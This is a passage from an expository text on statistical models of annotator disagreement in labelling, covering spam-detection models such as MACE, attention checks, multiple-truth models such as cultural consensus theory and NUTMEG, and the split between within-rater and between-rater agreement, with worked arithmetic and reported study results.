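Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built careless labeling into a single-truth model by giving every label a hidden switch. With probability θ_j, rater j is attentive and gives the correct label. Otherwise the rater is "spamming" and draws a label from a personal distribution ξ_j, which is the same for every item. If the correct label is k, the probability that rater j gives label l is

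θ_j [l = k] + (1 − θ_j) ξ_j(l)

where [l = k] is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. A random clicker has a θ_j near 0 and an even ξ_j. A rater who always answers "no" has a θ_j near 0 and a ξ_j concentrated on "no".

In MACE, an attentive rater is never wrong, so every label that differs from the inferred truth counts as spam. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the assumption keeps the number of parameters small. With three possible labels, MACE has three parameters per rater, compared with six for Dawid–Skene.

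On three language tasks with expert answers, MACE's estimated θ_j correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the raters' actual accuracy. Each rater's average kappa with the others correlated with accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. In simulations, MACE performed better with raters who clicked at random than with raters who always chose the first label.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, instead score raters by how much their labels depend on the correct answer. For yes-or-no labels, let α_j be the share of true yeses that rater j marks yes, and β_j the share of true noes that rater j marks no. A spammer is as likely to answer yes when the truth is no as when it is yes, so α_j = 1 − β_j. The score measures the distance from that case:

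S_j = (α_j + β_j − 1)²

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. It is also 1 for a rater who is always wrong, because we could reverse that rater's labels and recover the truth. Raykar and Yu use the score in an algorithm that repeatedly removes spammers and estimates the answers from the remaining raters. In their experiments, the algorithm was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer raters.

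With two labels, the quantity inside the parentheses is a rater's edge, and so is MACE's θ_j for anyone who does better than chance. Neither method therefore shows why a rater's labels depart from the inferred truth. A, who skips the longest 30% of comments, has a θ of 0.56 and a score of 0.31. Another rater reads every comment and is 90% accurate by a sincere standard, but that standard differs from the majority's on a quarter of comments. This rater's edge is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so MACE treats them as spamming 60% of the time, and Raykar and Yu's score is 0.16. Filtering by either measure would remove this rater before A. NUTMEG, a multiple-truth model, combines a spamming switch with separate answers for each group of raters.

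### Checking attention directly

Evidence from outside the labels can distinguish these two raters. Both can be given an instructed item, such as "choose Neutral", or a statement that almost nobody could truthfully accept, such as "I competed in the 1917 Summer Olympic Games", an example from Zorowitz and colleagues. They note that researchers use instructed items more often, although guidance from personality psychology advises against them.

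Projects can also record response times. Huang's *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* recommends response time as one of three checks that seldom flag attentive people (high specificity) but miss many careless ones (moderate sensitivity). In the study of students' moods, anxious and relaxed ratings became almost unrelated when students spent a second or less per question, though only 44 of 33,626 assessments were that fast. For raters like A and B, average speed matters less than whether they spend more time on longer comments.

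Choosing control items, which have known answers, requires similar care. A and B would do well on short ones and on long ones whose correct label is "not offensive". Only long comments that everyone would call offensive would reveal their careless labeling.

No single check is enough, because people who are careless in one part of a study may be attentive in another. Zorowitz and colleagues compared the 10% of participants who looked most suspicious on the survey checks with the 10% who did worst on the learning task, and the two sets overlapped by less than 40%. When they repeated the study with 393 new participants and a different task, screening by task performance alone did remove the false correlations, but they could not predict when that would work.

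Attention checks could also exclude people who are sincere but find it hard to concentrate. Zorowitz and colleagues looked for this in patients with clinically diagnosed depression. The patients failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions, and healthy participants failed one in 6 of 20. This gives no sign that depressed people fail the checks more often, but a sample of 35 patients and 17 healthy participants is too small to rule out a modest effect.

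### What consensus filters remove

Many projects still judge raters by their labels alone. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) lists agreement with other raters as a common measure of reliability, and removing low-reliability raters as one use of such measures. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the rater who agrees least always raises overall agreement, so this method gives no reason to stop until one rater remains. Higher agreement after the removals therefore can't show whether the people removed were careless.

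In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on two datasets that still included the raters whom the original projects had identified as spammers. In DICES-350, the set of conversations about safety that Kohli used, 19 of 123 raters were spammers. Kohli also counted 123 raters, which implies that the spammers' labels were part of Kohli's test. In the other dataset, a survey of crowd workers' opinions, 40 of 207 raters were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters using MACE, average kappa, and CrowdTruth, which gives disagreement less weight on ambiguous items, and then removed the lowest-ranked raters.

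In the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing someone improves the classification only if that person is a spammer, so at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were genuine respondents. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than keeping everyone when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and most accurate when they removed 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels generally moved away from those of the genuine raters, and the variety of labels usually fell too.

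The filters failed partly because they target the wrong behavior. They worked well on artificial spammers who clicked at random. But most of the real spammers had labels that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. On a divisive question, someone who always picks the most popular answer agrees with other people more often than a sincere dissenter does.

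In both datasets, between 15% and 19% of the raters were spammers, and removing that many raters by consensus would also have removed a substantial number of genuine ones. But these are only two datasets, and the original projects' lists of spammers may contain mistakes. The results also don't show whether the genuine raters removed shared a viewpoint.

*ARTICLE* (2024) judges raters by their consistency with themselves instead of their agreement with others. It uses in-context learning: a language model is given some of a rater's labeled texts as examples and then labels other texts in the same way. If the model's labels match the rater's, the rater seems to be applying a stable standard, whether or not other people share it. The paper compares this approach with CrowdTruth on two datasets of offensive speech.

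This is fairer to a consistent dissenter, but a rater can be consistent without paying attention. Someone who marks everything "not offensive" is perfectly predictable, and the habit of A and B is easy to learn from examples. A careful rater whose standard depends on context that the language model doesn't capture could receive a lower score than either of them.

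## Models that give each group of raters its own truth

MACE treats a careful rater whose standard differs from the majority's as spamming some of the time, because it allows only one true answer per item. A multiple-truth model gives each group of raters its own set of answers, so this rater can count as accurate by their group's standard. But the model must also infer the groups, and raters grouped together may share something other than a viewpoint.

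### The general mixture

Most multiple-truth models are mixtures, which treat the raters as members of several populations. A mixture describes how a table of labels could arise:

1. Each rater j belongs to a hidden group g_j. The share of raters in group g is w_g.
2. Each group has an answer key, in which t_gi is group g's answer to item i.
3. Rater j reports their group's answer with error. If that answer is k, they give label l with probability θ_j(k, l), as in the Dawid–Skene model.

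With only one group, this is the Dawid–Skene model. With more, we have to infer each rater's group as well as each item's answers. If we knew the keys and the error rates, the probability that rater j belongs to group g would be proportional to

w_g ∏_i θ_j(t_gi, y_ij)

where y_ij is the label that the rater gave item i. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and a rater who is 80% accurate has labeled 20 comments. The two keys agree on 15 of the comments, which therefore say nothing about the rater's group. On the other five, the rater matches the first key four times and the second key once. Each match multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favor of the key it matches, so the odds for the first group are 4³ = 64 to 1.

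The 15 undisputed comments still matter because they show how accurate the rater is. Someone who clicks at random has a 37.5% chance of matching one key or the other on at least four of the five disputed comments. If we assumed everyone was 80% accurate, we would assign such a rater to a group at odds of 64 to 1 or better. But random clickers also get about half of the undisputed comments wrong. Once the model estimates their accuracy at 50%, their labels fit both groups equally well.

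In practice we know neither the groups nor each group's answer key, so the algorithm estimates each from the other, much as expectation–maximization does with labels and accuracies. The model still assumes a single truth within each group, so a rater who sincerely disagrees with their own group counts as mistaken.

### Several cultures

Anthropologists needed such models for informants who do not share one culture. Anders and Batchelder (2013), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, developed a mixture for graded answers in which each subgroup has its own consensus. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a slider. Their model converts each slider position p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and describes the result as

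x_ij = a_j (t_gi + ε_ij) + b_j

Here t_gi is the answer of informant j's culture to question i, and ε_ij is a random error, which is larger for less knowledgeable informants and can be larger for harder questions. The other two terms describe how the informant uses the slider. A large a_j means the informant prefers the ends of the scale, and a positive b_j means they push every answer upward.

The model fixes the average b_j at zero within each culture, so if one culture's members all place the slider higher than everyone else, the model gives that culture higher answers, even though its members may only have a lower cut-off.

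Anders and colleagues prove that the correlation between two informants' answers is

corr(j, m) = r_j r_m ρ

where r_j and r_m are the informants' correlations with their own cultures' keys, and ρ is the correlation between the two keys. In a single culture ρ is 1, which leaves the product that the eigenvalue test relies on. With several cultures, each one tends to add a large eigenvalue, although a small culture or one whose key resembles another's may add very little.

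The researcher has to set the number of cultures in advance. Anders and colleagues recommend inspecting the eigenvalues and fitting models with a few plausible numbers of cultures. The researcher then runs a posterior predictive check with 500 simulated tables per model and keeps the smallest number of cultures that reproduces the real eigenvalues. This step has no fixed cut-off, so it requires judgment.

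The researcher also checks whether the questions are equally hard by calculating how much informants' answers vary on each question, then how much that variation differs between questions. If it differs much more in the real data than in the simulated tables, some questions may be harder than others.

On artificial data with three cultures of 20 informants each and 30 questions, the model assigned all 60 informants to the correct culture. A version that allowed for four cultures left one empty.

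Anders and colleagues then asked 66 people how important 30 habits were for good health, from drinking milk to not smoking. They compared the fits using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which penalizes complexity and is lower for better models.

| Model | DIC | Eigenvalues | Variation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One culture | 9044.3 | fails | not reported |
| Two cultures, equal difficulty | 9001.2 | passes | fails |
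| Two cultures, unequal difficulty | 9447.4 | passes, but second eigenvalue too small | passes |
| Three cultures, equal difficulty | 8996.0 | passes | passes |

They chose three cultures, with 39, 14 and 13 members. The evidence against a single culture is much stronger than the evidence for a third. Adding a third culture and letting difficulty vary each fixed the failed check on variation across questions. The DIC of the three-culture model is only about 5 points lower than that of the simpler two-culture model.

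The keys are easy to interpret. The largest group cared little about avoiding genetically modified food, while both smaller groups cared a lot. One of the smaller groups opposed animal products and the other favored them. The estimated errors were no larger in the smaller groups than in the largest, so the smaller groups don't look like people who clicked at random.

The survey also included a question about how concerned people were with healthy living, which the model did not use. The three groups averaged 77%, 87% and 83%, with the highest figure in the group that opposed animal products. This is only weak evidence that the groups differ in attitude, because the smaller groups have so few members and Anders and colleagues report no significance test.

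### Letting the number of groups vary

An infinite mixture model estimates the number of groups along with the other unknowns. It usually uses a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of groups but favors a few large ones. If we picture the raters arriving one at a time, the rater who arrives after n others joins an existing group of m members with probability m / (n + α) and starts a new group with probability α / (n + α), where α is a positive parameter of the prior. An infinite cultural consensus model assigns informants to cultures in this way.

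But the researcher still has to choose α or a prior for it, and this choice affects the result. With α = 1, the process produces an average of 2.9 groups among 10 raters and 4.8 among 66 before the model uses any labels. Informative labels can outweigh this prior expectation, but it may still influence the number of groups when labels are sparse.

In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) used a Dirichlet process to look for groups among ten raters, who each judged the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not racist. All ten agreed on only 29% of the comments, and the number each marked as racist ranged from 379 to 1,575.

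The answer keys in this model consist of severity scores instead of yes-or-no answers. If θ_gi is the severity of comment i according to group g, rater j in that group marks it racist with probability

Φ(λ_j θ_gi − γ_j)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A rater with a high λ_j follows the group's scale closely, and one with a high γ_j marks only severe comments as racist.

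The model divided the raters into a group of six and a group of four, whose severity scores correlated at 0.60. If the scores are roughly normal, this correlation means that about 30% of comments are more severe than average for one group and less severe than average for the other. Differences in raters' thresholds don't explain the grouping, because each group includes some raters with thresholds above 1.5 and some with thresholds near zero. The comments the groups disagreed on contained more political language than the others.

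Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale is not enough, but they don't report how well a model with one group fits. They compare two versions of their model, one that allows the groups' scores to be correlated and one that doesn't. The first predicts the labels better, which shows that the groups' judgments are related but doesn't test whether there are two groups. The correlation of 0.60 between the groups' scores is more relevant evidence, since two groups using the same scale should have scores that correlate at close to 1.

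Even if there are two scales, the raters may not hold different views about racism. They had minimal training, so the groups could have been using different definitions of the word. Cucco and colleagues describe some of the contested comments as ambiguous. Their model also assumes that every label is a genuine judgment, and they suggest adding terms for careless answers.

### Schools of thought

In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) also used a Dirichlet process, but grouped the workers separately for each task. They wanted to identify unreliable workers without assuming that a task has one correct answer. They assumed that reliable workers tend to agree with many others, and that the answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters.

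A task in their study usually combined several questions. For example, workers had to say which of 12 images contained a building, which gave each worker a list of 12 yes-or-no answers. The method has three steps:

1. For every pair of workers, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same group on that task. The probability falls as the distance between their lists of answers grows.
2. It adds up a worker's probabilities to get the expected size of their group. This avoids having to assign anyone to a definite group.
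3. It arranges the expected sizes in a table of workers by tasks and approximates each entry as λ_i μ_k, where λ_i is the reliability of worker i and μ_k is the clarity of task k.

The last step is a rank-one factorization, and a standard matrix decomposition provides the best fit directly.

Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They identified objects in three tasks, counted objects in four and picked the most beautiful images in two. The factorization left a residual 27% as large as the table, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Tian and Zhu consider this a good fit, but any table is close to rank one if different workers have similar group sizes on the same task.

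They also estimated reliability from the object and beauty tasks alone, then tested the scores on the counting tasks. In most comparisons, the workers with the highest scores gave much more consistent counts than those with the lowest. The ten most reliable workers overall gave average counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26, and the correct counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27. The averages for all 402 workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

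These results support using the method to find workers who count accurately, but not to protect minority views. Suppose 60 workers give one answer to every task and 40 give another. The expected group sizes are then 60 and 40 for every task, so the factorization fits perfectly and rates the minority workers two-thirds as reliable as the majority.

Something like this happened when workers had to count the humans in an image of 65 small human-shaped drawings. Some answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans. Tian and Zhu report that their method always rates the workers who answered 65 above those who answered zero, because more workers answered 65. But the disagreement seems to come from an ambiguous question, which one more sentence of instructions could have clarified.

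The clarity scores don't separate opinion from difficulty either. The lowest score, 10.2, was for counting 27 apples partly hidden in a tree, which has a correct answer. The two beauty tasks scored slightly higher, at about 12.

### Separating subjectivity from difficulty

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, criticize Tian and Zhu for not separating subjectivity from difficulty and for requiring every worker to answer every question. In their own model, a worker answers in two stages. The worker first forms a view of the correct answer based on their preferences and the question's features. They then report that view with a probability that depends, as in the exam models, on their expertise minus the question's difficulty. Otherwise they give one of the other answers at random.

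Jin and colleagues found that this model has too much freedom, because either stage alone can explain how workers split on a question.

The model therefore limits workers' views to a small number of shared preferences, and each worker has a probability of using each one. Different preferences then explain disagreement better than question difficulty does only if the same workers tend to side together on many questions. A general mixture detects the same pattern, but in this model a worker can switch preferences from one question to the next.

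The number of preferences still depends on how accurate we expect workers to be. If we assume that most answers are correct, the model needs more preferences to explain why they differ. Jin and colleagues deal with this by holding back one randomly chosen answer from each worker, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the held-back answers. They repeat this 100 times for each combination of settings and keep the combination with the best average accuracy.

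This guards against preferences that only fit noise, because those would not help predict new answers. But a habit or misconception shared by several workers would also improve the predictions, so the test can't distinguish it from a shared opinion.

After fitting the model, Jin and colleagues group workers with similar preferences and score a question's subjectivity by the expected number of different answers among the groups. They report that the model improved predictions of both correct answers and workers' next answers. But they use the largest group's answer as the predicted correct answer and check it against a single official answer, so accurate predictions don't show that the smaller groups' answers were valid.

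As motivation, Jin and colleagues compare two sets of yes-or-no labels. In one, workers decided whether two product descriptions referred to the same item, and in the other, whether an image contained a "fashion related item". A map of how often workers agreed shows three blocks for the fashion task and none for the product task, a difference they attribute to subjectivity.

The sparse data make the blocks hard to interpret. The fashion set has 11,511 labels from 199 workers, with three labels per image, so two workers had labeled only about 0.6 images in common on average. Jin and colleagues set agreement to almost zero for pairs with no images in common. Some blocks may therefore reflect which workers happened to label the same images. Even if the groups are real, they could reflect different interpretations of "fashion related".

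### Groups with different abilities

Some researchers look for groups of raters without assuming that their viewpoints differ. Kajino, Tsuboi and Kashima (2013) observe in *Clustering Crowds* that crowd workers tend to cluster by ability. Their method estimates these clusters while training a classifier on the workers' labels. The clusters make the classifier more robust, and the method also identified an outlier worker in one real data set.

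A multiple-truth model can assign different answers to groups of raters who differ only in ability. In the example from the discussion of item difficulty, the covariance was 0.41 for two novices, 0.81 for two experts and 0.45 for a novice and an expert.

A model with two truths but no item difficulty can reproduce these covariances exactly. The truths need a correlation of

0.45 / √(0.41 × 0.81) = 0.78

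which means that they differ on about 11% of comments. The model would describe the novices as people who are 82% accurate by a standard of their own, when in fact everyone is trying to report the same truth and the novices find half of the comments hard.

With enough raters, we could detect this mistake by checking individual comments. Novices who share a separate standard should mostly agree on the disputed comments, while novices who are struggling should split almost evenly on the hard ones. But if all the novices had the same misconception, they would agree on the wrong answers and the check would fail.

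### NUTMEG

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, avoid having to discover the groups. The researcher supplies each rater's group, usually from demographic information, and the model estimates one answer per item for each group. It extends MACE by first drawing an answer t_gi for each item i and group g, with all possible answers equally likely. MACE's hidden switch then works as before, except that an attentive rater gives their group's answer. The probability that rater j in group g gives item i the label l is therefore

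θ_j [l = t_gi] + (1 − θ_j) ξ_j(l)

where θ_j is again the chance that the rater is attentive, and ξ_j describes the labels they give when "spamming". Ivey and colleagues estimate the parameters with variational Bayes, which approximates the posterior instead of sampling from it. They use a prior under which raters are usually either very reliable or very unreliable.

If no member of a group labeled an item, NUTMEG can fill in that group's answer. It finds other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers, then averages the missing group's estimated answers to those items.

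The model assumes that every attentive member of a group gives the same answer. If the groups are men and women, for example, a woman's answer counts as spam when it differs from that of most other women. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this and that they use "spam" for every kind of deviation.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five labels, so a rater labeled about 17 items on average. The researchers varied the share of "divisive" items, on which the two groups had opposite answers, from 0 to 100%, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%.

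In a comparison of NUTMEG with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other single-truth methods, all recovered the majority's answers well. As the share of divisive items rose, the single-truth methods inevitably got more of the minority's answers wrong, because they return only one answer per item. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spamming rose from 0 to 25%. Its estimates of raters' attentiveness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

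The minority's answers were harder to recover because few of its members saw each item. With five labels per item, about a third of the items had no label from the minority and another 41% had only one. In a further simulation, Ivey and colleagues varied the minority's size and the number of labels, with 20% of items divisive and a spamming rate of 10%. NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers was:

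| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agree on 80% of the items, so using the majority's true answers for the minority would be right 80% of the time. NUTMEG was less accurate than that for a 10% minority with three or five labels per item, and for a 20% minority with three. Separate answers for each group are therefore useful only if there are enough labels to estimate them. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters from small groups instead of collecting more labels from everyone.

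Ivey and colleagues also tested how accurately NUTMEG estimated the share of items on which the groups disagreed. It overestimated disagreement when it was rare and underestimated it when it was common, and more spam made both errors larger. They attribute these errors to the strong effect of a few contrary labels when disagreement is very rare or very common.

We can see why with some simple arithmetic. Let d be the true share of disagreement and e the chance that exactly one group's estimated answer is wrong. With two labels, such an error turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa, so the estimated share is

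d (1 − e) + (1 − d) e

If e is 0.15, two groups that never disagree will seem to disagree on 15% of items, and two that always disagree will seem to disagree on only 85%. A project that finds 15% disagreement between men and women might therefore be seeing only estimation error. It could check by randomly assigning raters to two groups of the same sizes and running the model again.

The simulations show how well NUTMEG performs when its assumptions hold. The model received the correct groups, each group had one true answer per item, and spammers chose labels at random. No simulated raters carelessly defaulted to the same label or sincerely disagreed with their own group.

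To test NUTMEG on real labels, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a data set in which raters scored texts for politeness and offensiveness and gave their age, gender, race and education. They reduced the scores to two labels and ran NUTMEG separately for each demographic category. They then trained some language models on NUTMEG's answers, with a separate output for each group, and others on labels from majority voting, MACE or the individual raters. They measured how closely each model's predictions matched the distribution of labels within each group, using raters whose labels were not in the training data.

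For politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's answers did significantly better than all the others when the groups were based on age, gender or education, but not when based on race. This is better evidence of a real difference between groups than a good fit to the original labels would be, because the test used new people.

Whether NUTMEG's treatment of spam caused the improvement is less clear. The models trained on majority votes or MACE could only make one prediction for all groups. Comparing NUTMEG with a majority vote within each group would have been more informative. The test also used the new raters' raw labels, including any careless ones, so it didn't measure how well the models predicted each group's attentive judgments.

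The methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues interpret this as a lack of systematic variation between the groups, although the raters did disagree. Some texts were ambiguous, such as "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Others were friendly but vulgar, so the label depended on whether the rater considered swearing offensive. Raters who object to swearing might form a stable group with its own answers, but NUTMEG would find those answers only if the researcher had already grouped the raters that way.

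## Repeated ratings and the noise within one rater

Suppose that 70% of raters mark a comment offensive. Every rater might waver, with a 0.7 chance of saying yes on any given day, or 70% of the raters might always say yes and the rest always say no. If each rater labels the comment only once, the data look the same either way. Two raters drawn at random agree 58% of the time in both cases (0.7² + 0.3²).

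We can find out which is true by showing the comment to the same raters again. Raters with fixed answers would always repeat them, while wavering raters would repeat their first answer only 58% of the time, which is how often two different raters would agree.

### The agreement gap

Most raters probably fall somewhere between these extremes. For a given item, let p_jl be the probability that rater j gives label l on a fresh viewing. The chance that this rater gives the same label twice is the sum of p_jl² over the labels. Averaging over raters gives the within-rater agreement:

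W = Σ_l mean_j(p_jl²)

Two different raters label the item independently, so the agreement between raters is

B = Σ_l [mean_j(p_jl)]²

The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, and therefore

W − B = Σ_l Var_j(p_jl)

The gap between how often raters agree with themselves and how often two raters agree with each other equals the variance of the label probabilities across raters, summed over the labels. If 70% of raters always say yes and the rest always say no, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each label. The sum is 0.42, the difference between 100% self-agreement and 58% agreement between raters. If all raters have the same label probabilities, the gap is zero.

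The derivation assumes that raters don't remember their first label and that their probabilities stay the same between viewings. The gap between within-rater and between-rater agreement also reflects every difference between raters, whatever the reason. If half of the raters read the comment and always mark it offensive, while the other half flip a coin, within-rater agreement is 75% and between-rater agreement is 62.5%. The gap is 12.5 points, although no rater thinks the comment is inoffensive. Averaged over many items, the gap also includes differences in severity.

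### Splitting the variance

With ratings on a scale, we can separate severity from the rest. Write the rating that rater j gives item i on occasion t as

y_ijt = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijt

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the item's distance from that average, and b_j is the rater's severity. The rater-by-item interaction, c_ij, is the rater's stable departure on this item after accounting for severity and the item's average. The last term, e_ijt, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

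When each rater sees each item once, c_ij and e_ijt always appear added together, so the data can only reveal the variance of their sum. Repeats supply the missing piece, because two ratings of one item by one rater share the interaction but not the occasion. The covariances between pairs of ratings are:

| Pair of ratings | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Same item, different raters | item variance |
| Same rater, different items | rater variance |
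| Same rater and item, different occasions | item + rater + interaction variance |

Subtracting the item and rater variances from the covariance of repeated ratings leaves the interaction variance.

This method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides the variance of scores among its sources. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used it to measure how far people share their taste. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on seven-point scales, then to do it again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and their ratings varied as follows:

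| Source | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Changes between the two sessions account for the remaining variance, about 2%. Without the second session, the interaction and the residual would have formed a single component of 69.1% for artworks and 43.9% for faces. The repeated ratings show that about two-thirds of this component was stable for artworks, and somewhat less for faces.

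Leder and colleagues summarize the result with the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp's index, which divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction and item variances. The index was 0.74 for artworks and 0.36 for faces, so stable taste was mostly private for artworks and mostly shared for faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* applies the same index to voices and points out that it requires at least two sets of ratings from each rater.

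Correlations give a quicker version of the same comparison. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the second correlation by the first suggests that people shared about 91% of the stable variation in gender ratings but only about 60% of that in dominance ratings.

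### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized a similar breakdown in their book *Noise*. They call differences in severity between judges level noise. Pattern noise arises when judges respond differently to particular cases, and occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains, they combine these as

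system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

and treat occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance. Their pattern noise therefore corresponds to the interaction and the residual together. In the artwork ratings, squared level noise would be 13.2% of the variance and squared pattern noise 69.1%.

Kahneman and colleagues define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should ideally be identical. The term suits judges who sentence the same offender, but applying it to raters who like different artworks assumes that one rating is right. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applies this approach to machine learning and reports non-trivial noise in the labels of two benchmarks. An audit can't show how much of the pattern noise comes from stable differences between raters unless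 the raters rate the same items more than once.

The same limit affects a much larger study of grant applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, measuring how far each score was from the application's average. Stable tendencies of reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in this distance, differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% was residual. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous applications and the inherent variability of human judgment. But with only one score per reviewer and application, a reviewer's lasting preference for a certain kind of project would also end up in the residual, so the 55.2% could be mostly occasion noise or mostly settled differences of opinion.

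### Sixteen raters, two weeks apart

Researchers who collect labels for language processing seldom ask a rater to label the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. None of the 56 papers considered that a rater's inconsistency might be informative about anything other than quality.

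Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using both kinds of agreement to diagnose why raters disagree:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement within raters | Subjective | Straightforward |
| Low agreement within raters | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled | Systematic errors or changing values |

To test the scheme, they took 50 items that the original raters had disagreed on from each of four datasets. The tasks were identifying offensive language, classifying sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or whether a phrase refers to something (anaphora). They recruited crowd workers in the United States and invited them back after two weeks. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

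| Task | Agreement within raters | Agreement between raters | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

The last column divides the rate at which raters disagreed with themselves by the rate at which they disagreed with one another. Overall, these rates were 25.8% and 33.3% of items, a ratio of about 0.77. We would therefore expect most of the disagreement between two raters even if one rater had rated the items twice, two weeks apart. The remaining 7.5 points include the effects of all stable differences between raters, such as how severe they were and how carefully they read.

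For offensive language, the gap is 6.1 points. With two labels, the variance of the raters' probabilities of saying "offensive" is half the gap, so the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points. On a typical item, then, the raters differed somewhat in how likely they were to say "offensive", but they were far from splitting into two groups that always gave opposite labels.

These figures come from 16 people and 200 items that had already proved divisive. The gap is about four times the standard error implied by the variation across items, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 77% share might be quite different for a random sample of items or another pool of raters. We also don't know how consistent the 14 people who dropped out would have been. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may have been due to inattention.

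An earlier experiment gives similar results for texts that the researchers had not selected for disagreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual raters to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and repeated the task after two to eight weeks. The 22 raters who passed every attention check agreed with themselves 74.5% of the time and with one another 64.2% of the time, so they disagreed with themselves about 71% as often as they disagreed with one another. Half of the repeats were translations into the rater's other language, but this did not lower self-agreement. The majority label changed on 11.6% of the texts.

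### Why the two-by-two scheme failed its test

Abercrombie and colleagues expected offensive language and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks. Under their scheme, raters should have been more consistent with themselves on the subjective tasks, but they weren't. The gap between raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other was largest for entailment, one of the linguistic tasks.

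The researchers also asked two experts in language processing to label each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts resolved their disagreements by discussing them with a third person. If the scheme worked, items with different expert labels should have had different combinations of agreement rates. The differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

The experts themselves had trouble applying the categories. Before discussion, their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Labels this unreliable could not have confirmed even a good scheme, so the result is weak evidence against this one.

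The agreement rates for individual items were also imprecise. Each item had only 16 repeated labels, so its self-agreement rate had a sampling error of about 10 percentage points. That error alone would produce roughly 40% of the variance in self-agreement across items. It may also explain why 9% of the items had high agreement between raters but low agreement within them. By the gap formula, agreement within raters can be lower than agreement between them only because of sampling error or real changes between rounds.

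The scheme might still fail in a larger experiment, because it assumes that ambiguous items make each rater inconsistent. Some do, when a rater notices one meaning today and another next week. But a rater who takes "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." to be a place will probably do so again, and another rater may consistently call it an organization, so the scheme would classify the item as subjective. Conversely, someone who understands a comment can be unsure whether it is offensive and answer differently each time, and the scheme would then suggest that the comment is ambiguous.

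### Removing the noise from a test set

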